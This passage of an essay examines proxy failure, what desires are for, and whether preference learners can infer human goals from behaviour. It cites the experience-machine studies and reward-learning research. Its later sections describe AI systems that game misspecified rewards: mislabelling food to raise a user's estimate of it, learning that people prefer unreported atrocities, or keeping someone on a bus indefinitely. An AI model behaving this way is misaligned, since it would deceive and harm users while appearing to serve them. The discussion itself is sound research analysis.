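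Laws and social customs can help or hinder a person's own efforts. In the invented case, a tax that cut the net reward from sweets from 3 units to 0.5 would send the person back to fruit. The tax helps them if they want health, but if they want the taste, it leaves them with 10 units of reward instead of 30. This is one reason economists disagree about whether governments should steer people's choices.

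John and colleagues expect proxies to diverge less from goals when the regulators themselves are under selection. A firm that rewards its sales staff for making useless phone calls may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to step in first. The nearest equivalent for brains is natural selection. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, gives the example of a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, and notes that such corrections take generations.

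### Whether having many goals protects a person

People want to eat, drink, sleep, see friends and finish what they are doing, and these goals compete. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) consider this competition a central defence against such failure. They describe separate circuits in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating, and a more flexible set of learned goals. Each goal is a proxy for fitness, and together they approximate it better when they are in balance than when one dominates. On this view, addiction is the system getting stuck on a single goal. Sacco similarly argues that bodies regulate many needs at once and don't maximise pleasure or any other single quantity.

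Suppose the person in the invented case instead always spends five units of effort on food and five on friends, and that each unit of effort on friends yields one unit of reward and one of companionship. Sweets can then divert only the effort spent on food. The person keeps all 5 units of companionship and loses 5 units of health, which is half the loss when food was the only goal.

But this depends on the two halves staying separate. John and colleagues argue that the brain needs something like a common currency to rank very different options against each other, and that dopamine helps to provide it. Sweetness imitates one input to that ranking, whereas a drug acts on the dopamine signal itself. The drug can therefore rank above friends as well as fruit, and reduced sensitivity to dopamine then makes both less attractive. So competing goals should protect people better against products that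 exploit one appetite than against drugs that affect the common signal.

Neth points out that adding proxies also doesn't help with something that none of them tracks. In another commentary on the article, Heather Browning and Walter Veit are more hopeful. They work on animal welfare, where scientists long relied on stress indicators such as hormone levels, and partly for this reason overlooked whether animals had good experiences. Browning and Veit think that a few carefully chosen measures, each causally tied to a different part of welfare, could be enough. That may be realistic when a scientist can choose the measures, but nobody chose people's inborn appetites.

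A further problem with diversity as a defence is that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues treat fitness as what a balance of goals protects. A woman who gives up most other activities to write novels, and has no children, has let one goal dominate. That may be bad for her fitness, but it doesn't necessarily mean her motivation has gone wrong.

### Rewards that compete by their timing

John and colleagues allow the brain's goal to be fitness, utility or wellbeing. Ainslie objects that selection is too slow for fitness to guide anyone's choices within a lifetime, so a person's goals must depend on reward. He notes that birth control can increase people's welfare while reducing how many children they have. But if reward underlies both addictions and ordinary goals, dopamine alone can't distinguish them. Ainslie proposes that they differ in timing, because an addictive proxy leads to only a temporary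 preference, while a goal is an objective that survives such preferences.

One cause of temporary preferences is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. A common formula is

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the reward's full value, D is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts delay. Suppose that k is 1 when delay is in days, and that someone can have either an evening's drinking worth 5 or a clear head the next morning worth 8:

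| | Value of drinking | Value of a clear head |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before the evening | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| When the evening comes | 5 | 8/2 = 4 |

The person prefers the clear head until about 16 hours before the first drink, and then prefers the drink. By Ainslie's test, the clear head is their goal and the drink is a *hijacker*. A sudden surge of appetite can also reverse the preference, because people tend not to anticipate some of their future cravings.

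This test uses the person's own preferences rather than fitness. It also fits people who take a drug to reduce their appetite, since their wish to lose weight lasts through many tempting desserts. But it treats any lasting preference as a goal, so smoking would count as one for someone who smokes contentedly for forty years, even if it kills them. Ainslie accepts something close to this, writing that a stable addiction would differ from a normal goal only in its eventual effect on fitness. The test should probably also count preferences after the event. A shy man may want to stay at home every day except the evening of a party, then be glad for years that he went.

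### A goal that somebody misses

Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, proposes that whether proxies fail or succeed depends on the wider view one takes of the system. John and colleagues had already granted much of this in their own article, writing that a claim of failure is specific to the regulator's goal. They use the term *proxy appropriation* for cases where a failure at one level serves a goal at another. Their main example is the artificial sweetener aspartame, which dieters buy because it defeats the purpose for which taste receptors evolved. They suggest that companies do something similar when they profit from fast food that people eat compulsively.

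| Goal | Diet drink, bought to lose weight | Fast food, eaten despite a resolution to diet |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in energy | Missed | Met |
| Losing weight | Met | Missed |
| The seller's profit | Met | Met |

Once someone has chosen a row, whether the goal was met is a matter of fact, so Pernu's point doesn't imply that proxy failure is imaginary. But it doesn't settle which row to use to judge whether a person's motivation has failed them.

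Goodhart's law applies only when a goal is missed, and the main difficulty in applying it to one person is identifying that goal. The officials in Hanoi could say what they wanted before they paid for the first rat, but nobody wrote down a goal for a person's liking for sweets. In the invented case, the move from 10 and 10 to 30 and 0 is a disaster for someone who wants health, but it triples what someone who wants only the reward gets.

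The economists Becker and Murphy argue that an addict who takes drugs thereby reveals a preference for taking them, a position that would remove the problem. John and colleagues reply that this excludes proxy failure by assumption, and that their own account requires only that people's choices and real preferences are not automatically the same. That requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the real preferences. John and colleagues say their account works whether the goal is fitness, utility or wellbeing. It does give an answer for each, but the answers conflict. A couple who use contraception for life have missed the goal if it is fitness, but may have met it if it is wellbeing.

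Jonathan Bartlett, in another commentary on the article, warns that without a clear method an investigator may assign purposes to a system ad hoc. He recommends a criterion from the philosophers Mossio and Bich, which counts a process as goal-directed if reaching the goal takes energy and helps the system maintain itself. By this criterion, getting enough energy is a goal of the body, and a diet of only aspartame would not meet it. The criterion is less useful for identifying what a person wants. People climb dangerous mountains and go on hunger strikes, and these are their own aims even though they don't help maintain the body. Bartlett claims only that the criterion identifies some goals.

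Neth shows that proxy failure can be diagnosed with little information about what someone values, and without putting numbers on those values. His condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if something the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and any situation with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. A man who drinks meets the condition if he has a few friends and would rank his present life above any life with none, however much he enjoyed the drinking.

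However, the ranking has to be his own. Neth starts from a true utility function and leaves open whether it represents moral, aesthetic or personal value. Neth's theorem shows what happens to people who care about something their proxy ignores, but not whether a particular person cares about it. A biologist who ranked lives by number of descendants could use the same theorem to show that contraception is a failure.

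Goodhart's law fits a man who resolves to drink less, pours the wine away and regrets the evenings when he gives in, because all three suggest that drinking keeps him from something he wants. It is much harder to apply to a woman who enjoys sweet drinks, has never thought about calories and has no regrets. The evolutionary history of her taste for sweetness doesn't show that she wants energy, so there may be no goal that she is failing to reach.

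People's goals can also change as they pursue a proxy. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases in which a simple measure replaces richer values, as when someone who took up walking for their health comes to care about their step count. Neth explains the harm as proxy failure, because maximising the step count eventually damages health. That explanation assumes the person's values stay the same, but Ainslie points out that a proxy can become a goal itself. If the walker now cares about steps and no longer about health, walking 30,000 steps on a sore knee meets their current goal, even though it fails their original one.

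## What a desire is a desire for

If someone now walks only to raise a step count, whether they have failed at anything depends on what they want, and the walking alone doesn't show that. Philosophers of mind have a similar problem with frogs. A frog snaps at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Usually this is a fly, but the frog would snap just as readily at a dark pellet. The brain state that sets off the snap might represent a small dark moving thing, a fly or food. If it represents food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it represents a small dark moving thing, the frog was right about what it saw and was just unlucky.

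### The frog and the dark speck

Many philosophers try to answer by appealing to biological function. A heart thumps as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. *Teleological* theories hold that what a mental state represents depends on functions like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains how this makes room for error. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, and a signal can likewise have the function of indicating food even if it sometimes goes off when there is none. On a cruder theory, a state represents whatever causes it. A pellet that caused the frog's state would then be one of the things it represents, and the frog could never be wrong.

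The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that functions are not precise enough to settle what a brain state means. Nearly all the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were flies. A frog whose brain state meant "fly" would have snapped at the same things, and left as many descendants, as a frog whose brain state meant "small dark moving thing". The history of selection therefore fits both descriptions of the function equally well. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories.

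Ruth Millikan replies that we should look at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, that is the system for catching prey. Suppose 95 of every 100 snaps by ancestral frogs caught an insect and 5 caught a drifting seed. Only the 95 fed the frog, so only they help to explain why the prey-catching system survived. Those snaps helped the frog because they caught food, so Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food" and that a snap at a seed is an error.

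Karen Neander instead considers what the system that produces the signal is built to detect. All 100 snaps followed the sight of something small, dark and moving. The frog's eyes help it feed by responding to those features, and they can't respond to nutritional value, which is invisible. So the signal means something like "small dark moving thing", and the frog that snaps at a seed has seen correctly. Neander also argues that Millikan's answer fits badly with the work of vision scientists, who assume that the brain registers visible surfaces before it represents anything behind them.

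Both replies give the signal a definite meaning, but they pick out different parts of the same history, and they disagree about sweetness. For Millikan, the consumer of the tongue's signal is the system for eating and digesting, which needed energy, whereas for Neander the tongue detects molecules that fit the sweet receptor.

| What the person tastes | If the taste means "energy" (Millikan) | If the taste means "sweet molecules" (Neander) |
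|---|---|---|
| Sugared drink | Correct | Correct |
| Diet drink | False alarm | Correct |
| Antifreeze | False alarm | Correct |

Even within each theory, the answer isn't fully clear. Critics of Millikan point out that catching a fly did a frog little good if the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so on her theory the frog's signal might mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Similarly, sugar mainly helped people who were short of energy. If sweetness means "energy that I need", a sugared drink after a large lunch also produces a false signal. On Neander's theory, artificial sweeteners fool the receptor if its job was to detect sugars, but not if its job was to detect anything that fits it.

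Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's view. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means that there are no snorf in that direction, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

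Millikan accepts this result. She argues that what causes a signal can differ from what it represents. Otherwise, a tortoise could never think that food lies in some direction, because nutrition is invisible. Another defender, Price, adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at flowers. But people often climb hills to see the sunrise, and a kimu may never have seen a snorf. The flag is a cue without its target, so enthusiasm for it is good evidence that kimu want to see red.

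### From taste to desire

Knowing what the tongue's signal represents isn't enough to know what someone wants, because a runner may taste only that a drink is sweet and want it for the energy. David Papineau applies the teleological approach directly to desires. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that explains why selection favoured it. A craving for sweet things would then be a desire for energy, because selection favoured such cravings for the energy they brought.

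If a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for, it is hard to say which effect that is. Cravings for sweetness led to energy, energy to survival and survival to descendants, and selection depended on the whole chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the similar point that a person may want sex and not babies, even if babies explain why the desire evolved. New desires are another problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, perhaps to prove Papineau wrong. Nobody has had this desire before, so selection can't have favoured it for its effects.

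Papineau can reply that people build new desires out of concepts they already have. This is plausible, but it weakens the link between desires and evolution. If a person can combine concepts into a desire to dance in carrots, she can also want sweetness or nourishment for its own sake, whatever her ancestors' cravings were for.

### What people might want

The simplest account of human desire is that people want whatever they choose. Its advantage is that nobody has to claim to know another person's wants better than that person's conduct shows. But a man who drinks antifreeze because he thinks it is cordial has chosen something he doesn't want. A defender of the account can reply that he really chose cordial, but that reply depends on his beliefs, so his choice alone no longer identifies what he wanted. A choice also doesn't show which feature of a thing attracted the person, as with the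 grocery app's customer who buys a sugared drink every afternoon.

If people want pleasure rather than sweetness, it is easy to explain why they don't want a third can that tastes just as sweet as the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes an argument by Silverstein that pleasure determines how all our desires form, including those that seem to be for something else. This may be true of how desires begin. A woman may have come to love her garden because she enjoyed working in it, but she may now want its roses to outlive her, even though she won't be there to enjoy them.

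Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and James Griffin all gave a central place to what people would want if they were well informed. Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts. Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Griffin connected well-being with the desires people would have if they understood the nature of the things they desire. The antifreeze case is easy to explain on these accounts, since the man would have put down the bottle if he had known what was in it. But an informed person need not prefer the target. One drinker who learns that her cola contains no energy may stop buying it, while another may be pleased.

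But information can also give a person new desires. Someone who takes a course on wine may come to want dry wines, but this doesn't show that she wanted them all along. Informed-desire accounts mainly concern which desires are rational or what makes a life go well. They can be right about that and still be a poor guide to what a person wants now.

A desire may also have several objects. Someone who prefers a sugared drink to a diet one that tastes the same, and the diet one to water, seems to want both energy and sweetness. In other cases there may be no fact about which she wants. If she has only had sugared drinks, she has never had to choose between sweetness and energy, and when diet drinks become available she may form a preference rather than discover one. This resembles Fodor's point about the frog. But lack of experience alone doesn't make a desire indeterminate, since a person who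 has never seen a wax apple already wants an apple she can eat. Indeterminacy is more plausible when someone's answer about what she wants changes with the wording of the question.

### Valuing a cue for itself

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), another essay by Yudkowsky, argues that people can value what they evolved to like without any obligation to pursue fitness. He reasons that selection built reward signals for events such as eating fat long before any animal could plan far ahead. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get these rewards, because this took a much smaller change to the brain than rebuilding it around a desire for descendants. The result was many separate desires instead of one. People now seek chocolate, Bach's music and sex with birth control whether or not these lead to children. Yudkowsky accepts that selection gave us these tastes but doesn't think their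 origin counts against them.

The origin of a desire doesn't bind the person who has it. A man who took up the piano to please his parents can go on playing for the music after they die. Supporters of teleological theories should agree, because they treat function as descriptive. Even if Millikan is right that a diet drink sets off a false alarm, it doesn't follow that the drinker should mind.

But the argument only distinguishes desires from fitness. It doesn't show whether a desire is for a cue or for the thing the cue stands for. Yudkowsky says that people love sugar and fat and also love their sons and daughters. A parent who loves a daughter wants her to do well, and no sensation would be a substitute. So his list includes both desires for cues and desires for things in the world, and we can't tell which are which just by knowing that they all evolved. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*,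 he says he likes the taste of chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and would be happy for someone to redesign either the chocolate or his biochemistry. He seems to want the taste and his health, and to care little about the energy chocolate provides.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, the user plugs in for life and forgets doing it, and everyone else can plug in too. The machine provides the cues without the things they stand for, and the user never notices. Someone who wanted only experiences should choose to plug in.

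Nozick expected most people to refuse. Philosophers have usually treated refusal as evidence against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that this argument infers what is good for people from what they value. The experiments bear more directly on what people want, because that question doesn't depend on the inference.

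De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's case by telling students that they were already in an experience machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, compared Nozick's case with one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now choose one of the two for good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked adults in the United States about entering a machine themselves. In one version, their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

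| Experimenter | Choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine or reality | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for a millionaire's life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
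| Weijers | Enter a machine or stay in reality | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard attributes his results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Many people who imagine already living in a machine want to stay in it, just as people who think they live in reality want to stay there. If he is right, refusing Nozick's machine isn't evidence that anyone values reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests that dislike of risk may contribute too.

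The prison result is weaker support for this than it might seem, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but doesn't mention that reality was a prison. The machine was also the status quo in the Monaco case, where far fewer people stayed in it, so the students were clearly comparing the two lives as well as sticking with the familiar one.

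Acceptance rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Weijers's case about Boris. Weijers attributes 16 points to rewording that removed distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between the two lives. Only the last change addresses status quo bias alone, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken it. The bias is probably real here, but it explains only part of the difference.

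Rowland objects that people who sent the first Boris into the machine may still have valued reality but thought that so much extra pleasure outweighed it. When he removed the extra pleasure, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia calls it a serious mistake not to let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A bigger problem is that Boris lost no pleasure by living in reality. Even someone who saw only a small chance that reality mattered slightly would choose it for him, so the result shows that people give reality some weight but not how much.

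Basil Smith raised another objection, that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they know there. Weijers's later experiment supports the idea that relationships matter. In both of its scenarios, respondents expected to meet improved versions of their family and friends inside the machine, but they were much more willing to enter when the real people had already gone. They may have wanted the people themselves and not just the experience of their company. Or they may have expected to be lonely outside, which would be a reason to enter even for someone who wanted only pleasure. A third scenario, in which the family stays but never gets in touch, would help to separate these explanations.

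Many respondents also ignore the conditions of the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Löhr found this in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did, and philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to another. Some people in these experiments worried that the machine might fail. Others said that they couldn't ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. All of these answers are distractions in a test of hedonism about well-being, but only the worry about failure is a distraction when the question is what people want. A man who refuses a lifetime of pleasure because his girlfriend would be sad wants something other than his own experience.

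Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better but still lets them perceive the world as it is. The share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. People are apparently more willing to accept artificial pleasure than to lose contact with what their pleasures are about. The familiarity of pills may also explain some of the increase.

### Four tests

Nozick's case is one of several ways to find out whether a person wants a cue or its target. The most direct is outcome devaluation, the test in which some rats kept pressing a lever after illness had put them off the sugar. Suppose a woman fills up on bread and then someone offers her her usual sugared drink. If she still wants it, she probably wants the sweetness, though a craving for energy may take time to fade after she eats, or she may drink from habit. If she refuses, she may have wanted energy,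 or a full stomach may have made sweetness less pleasant. Offering her a calorie-free version would help to show which, as with the overfed buyer of diet drinks.

A different test is to correct a false belief. Suppose a man enjoys warm messages every evening from someone he met online, and then learns that a program writes them. If he loses interest, he presumably wanted a person to care about him. Someone who thinks people want the cue can reply that he only wanted the pleasant feeling, and that learning the truth spoiled it. If he keeps reading, he may want the messages themselves. But he may also keep reading because he doesn't fully believe the news, or because the urge to check his phone persists whatever he believes, just as people stay afraid of a snake they know is harmless.

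An experimenter could instead tell him from the start that one correspondent is a program and the other is a real person, and let him choose. Choosing the program suggests that he wants the messages, but he may choose it only because it is easier, as pornography is easier to get than a partner. Choosing the person suggests that he wants the target, unless the program writes duller messages or he is embarrassed to be seen using it. A fair comparison would make the messages equally good, the choice private and the effort the same. The experimenter could then make the real correspondent gradually harder to reach until he switched. If he would put up with a lot of extra trouble for a real person, he strongly prefers the person to the program.

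The last test is to ask what he would choose if he would never learn the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia describes Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all pretending. Suppose the man with the messages can choose between a life like that and an equally happy one in which the affection is real, and that he will forget having chosen. If he chooses the real affection, he cares about something that will make no difference to how his life feels. A defender of pleasure can reply that the thought of living among pretenders upsets him now, or that he chose reality because he gave up no happiness by doing so. The experimenter could test the second reply by making the life with real affection slightly less happy. If he chooses the pretence when it is much happier, he may still value real affection,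 but less than the extra happiness. If he chooses it for a tiny gain, it is hard to argue that real affection matters to him, unless he hasn't understood the choice.

Some of these replies become less convincing when one person takes several tests. An automatic urge might explain why the man keeps reading the messages at midnight, but it doesn't explain well why he would also choose the program over an equally good real correspondent the next morning, with no phone in the room. The same person's results can also differ from one desire to another. A mother might happily switch to diet cola and never think about the missing calories. But although she can only infer that her son is well from signs such as his letters, she would probably refuse a lifetime of cheerful letters in place of his being well, even if she knew she would never find out how he really was.

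## What a preference learner can infer from behaviour

An experimenter can tell a person the truth about a drink and then watch what they choose. A preference learner often has only a list of past purchases, which reflect the person's mistakes as well as their wants.

### Candy or lentils

Imagine a program that orders food for a woman after watching her choose many times between candy and lentils. On some invented scale, candy has a sweetness of 3 and a nutrition of 0.3, while lentils have a sweetness of 0.2 and a nutrition of 1. Suppose that her chance of choosing a food rises with the exponential of its utility to her:

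P(candy) = exp(U_candy) / (exp(U_candy) + exp(U_lentils)).

Under this *softmax* rule she sometimes picks the food she values less, but rarely if the difference is large. Her choices then depend on what she wants and on what she believes:

| What she wants | What she believes | Utility of candy | Utility of lentils | Picks candy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Anything | 3 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Nutrition | The truth | 0.3 | 1 | 33% |
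| Nutrition | That a food is as nourishing as it is sweet | 3 | 0.2 | 94% |

Each time a shopper picks candy, the odds that she wants sweetness, rather than wanting nutrition and having accurate beliefs about food, rise by a factor of about 2.8. Five candies in a row multiply those odds by about 185. But a preference learner can't distinguish a shopper who wants sweetness from one who wants nutrition and wrongly believes candy provides it, however many purchases it observes, because both pick candy equally often.

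Correcting the woman's belief makes the two desires lead to different choices. After reading a label and believing it, she will still pick candy 94% of the time if she wants sweetness, but only 33% of the time if she wants nutrition.

Suppose, however, that she now picks candy 70% of the time. The difference in utility must then be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. She may want both things, with a weight w on sweetness and 1 − w on nutrition:

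2.8w − 0.7(1 − w) = 0.85, so w = 0.44.

Or she may want only nutrition but have a bias b towards candy, perhaps from habit:

−0.7 + b = 0.85, so b = 1.55.

A program acting on the first explanation would keep ordering candy fairly often, while one acting on the second might move candy to the bottom of the screen.

A third food could help to distinguish a mixed preference from a habit that applies only to candy. Dried figs, for example, might have a sweetness of 2 and a nutrition of 0.8. Offered figs or lentils, a woman with the mixed preference would pick figs 66% of the time, while one with the candy habit would pick them 45% of the time. But the bias might grow with sweetness instead of applying only to candy. A woman might want only nutrition but choose a little carelessly, so that each unit of nutrition counts for 0.56, and feel an unwelcome pull of 0.44 for each unit of sweetness. For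 every pair of foods, she would choose each one as often as the woman with the mixed preference does, and the two would differ only in whether they want the sweetness.

### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A learner sees only the behaviour, which any reward function could produce with a suitable planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

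If a woman always buys candy, she may want candy and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want to avoid candy but reliably act against that preference. Or she may want nothing and buy candy by reflex. Watching her in more shops won't rule out any of these explanations.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help to identify what a person wants from her behaviour. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases is long, whereas "she wants to do whatever she does" adds almost no length to a description of her behaviour. An account on which she wants the reverse of what she seems to want is about as simple as the realistic one, because it only changes the sign of the reward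 and of the planner, the part that turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because they depend on the programming language. An unusual language might avoid them, but it would be a poor basis for helping people.

People do seem to recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which no amount of observation could supply. The label test relied on such assumptions. It separated the two women only if we assume that someone who believes a label will act on it to get what she wants.

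Armstrong and Mindermann object to inferring what a person wants by treating an apparent bias as behaviour that made sense in an ancestral environment. This assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. For the candy buyer, it would also assume an answer to what the program has to find out, which is whether the buyer wants the cue or the thing it stands for.

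A learner can also use what it knows about a person's other aims. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people's values have a rational structure, which lets a system infer some of them from others. If the woman has also asked for a marathon training plan, the program has some reason to think she cares about nutrition. But it still has to assume that her request reflects her wants better than her shopping does.

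### Building in particular mistakes

A more practical approach is to specify which mistakes people are likely to make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes nearby rewards more tempting. It uses a person's actions to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discount rates.

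In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A learner that recorded only her meal would conclude that she prefers donuts. But if she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Her route suggests that she set out for the café and gave in to temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The learner considers both explanations.

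The learner then observed someone choose the donut shop in two episodes and the café in one. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A learner that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as random noise.

However, 0.59 is not much better than even odds, and it depends on the researchers' starting assumptions. The probability rises if they assume that people rarely act at random. Evans and colleagues also compared the learner with human judges, who rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. But those judges had already seen two episodes in which the person seemed to prefer the café. The learner's agreement with them shows only that it reasons as people do, and people might all make the same mistake about someone who simply loves donuts.

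The method works best on mistakes that researchers already understand. It could help with the woman who believes that sweet food is nourishing, because false beliefs are among the mistakes it covers. It could not be used to tell whether her pull towards sweetness is a temptation or a preference unless someone had first decided how the two differ. Evans and colleagues distinguish them by timing, much as Ainslie does when he asks which preferences last.

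### Wanting what the evidence is evidence of

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why even someone who made no mistakes in reasoning would be hard to help. People mostly care about *latent variables*, quantities in their picture of the world that they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. They act on their estimates of these quantities, but they want the quantities themselves to be a certain way.

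In the candy example, nutrition is a latent variable. The misinformed woman estimates the nutrition of candy at 3 when it is really 0.3. A program that maximised her estimate would order candy. It could raise her estimate further by mislabelling the lentils as well. She would then be pleased with every meal while becoming malnourished.

Wentworth's example is an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. But they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out, so the system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead works only if they can foresee what those actions would do.

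Behaviour also can't show how much people care about things their choices don't affect. A man may want a stranger on another continent to be happy, or a friend who disappeared ten years ago to have had a good life, but nothing he buys will reveal either wish.

The problem is stranger when the latent variable doesn't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A case closer to food is a man who drinks vegetable juice to flush out "toxins" that no chemist could find. A system that convinces him the toxins are gone changes his estimate without giving him what he wants. But if the system concludes that it can do nothing for him, it may overlook a wish to be healthy that he expressed in mistaken terms.

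One commenter on the essay replies that the program should learn how the man would want it to handle such cases, rather than impose its own translation. The commenter also points out that the program can't just replace a person's beliefs with its own. If the woman doesn't trust its claim that candy lacks nutrition, she has no reason to trust its plan to send her lentils. If she does trust the claim, a program that reasoned from her beliefs would send lentils too. This is a good argument for explaining the evidence to her first, though it helps little if she trusts the wrong sources.

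### Means mistaken for ends

Suppose the woman begins to choose lentils. She may have come to enjoy them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the program should find more lentil recipes, and in the second it should look for a healthier candy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce a more general result. If a learner assigns even a little intrinsic value to something a person wants only as a means, the learner can do as badly as possible by that person's own standard.

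The proof uses a simple world with three states. Suppose a woman loves a certain festival. Each day she is at home, she has a 1% chance of getting a ticket. If she gets one, she spends the next day on a crowded bus, which she hates, and the day after that at the festival, then returns home. A day at home is worth 0 to her, a day on the bus −1 and a day at the festival 100. On average she waits 100 days for a ticket, so each round takes 102 days and brings her 99 units, or 0.97 a day.

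Suppose a learner's estimate of what she enjoys is 97% her real reward and 3% each state's *value*, meaning how much she can look forward to from there. The bus has a high value because the festival comes next.

| | Her real reward | Reward the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| A day at home | 0 | 0 |
| A day on the bus | −1 | 1.9 |
| A day at the festival | 100 | 100 |
| Daily average if she goes to the festival whenever she can | 0.97 | 1.0 |
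| Daily average if she stays on the bus for ever | −1 | 1.9 |

A learner that maximised the inferred reward would keep her on the bus for the rest of her life. With these numbers, a share of just over 2% is enough.

Marklund and colleagues also explain how such a mixture can arise. One common method learns rewards from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip leads. The woman would choose a clip of herself boarding the bus over one of herself staying at home, although nothing good happens in either. If each clip covers a single step and people judge this way, the learned reward is the value of each state, up to a constant.

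Something like this has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. A program that learned its reward from human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Going without washing for a minute is a step towards recovery, but a program that treated this step as the goal might get a patient to repeat it and never ask for longer, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward.

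The danger is greatest when the end is rare or hard to repeat and the means is unpleasant but easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state world, and they acknowledge that their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. Mistaking a means for an end is also less serious when the means is harmless to repeat, as many are. For example, a program that mistook lentils for an end would cook too many of them.

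Natural selection, too, has led animals to value means as well as ends, and in Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulations, agents rewarded for both were more successful. But the researchers chose the mixture of rewards that worked best. When a learner infers rewards from choices, its mixture goes unchecked unless people notice the result and correct it.

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a possible remedy in which the learner assumes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect to follow, and estimates the two separately. This should help if people do judge that way, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method can separate means from ends perfectly.

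### Whether there is one answer to find

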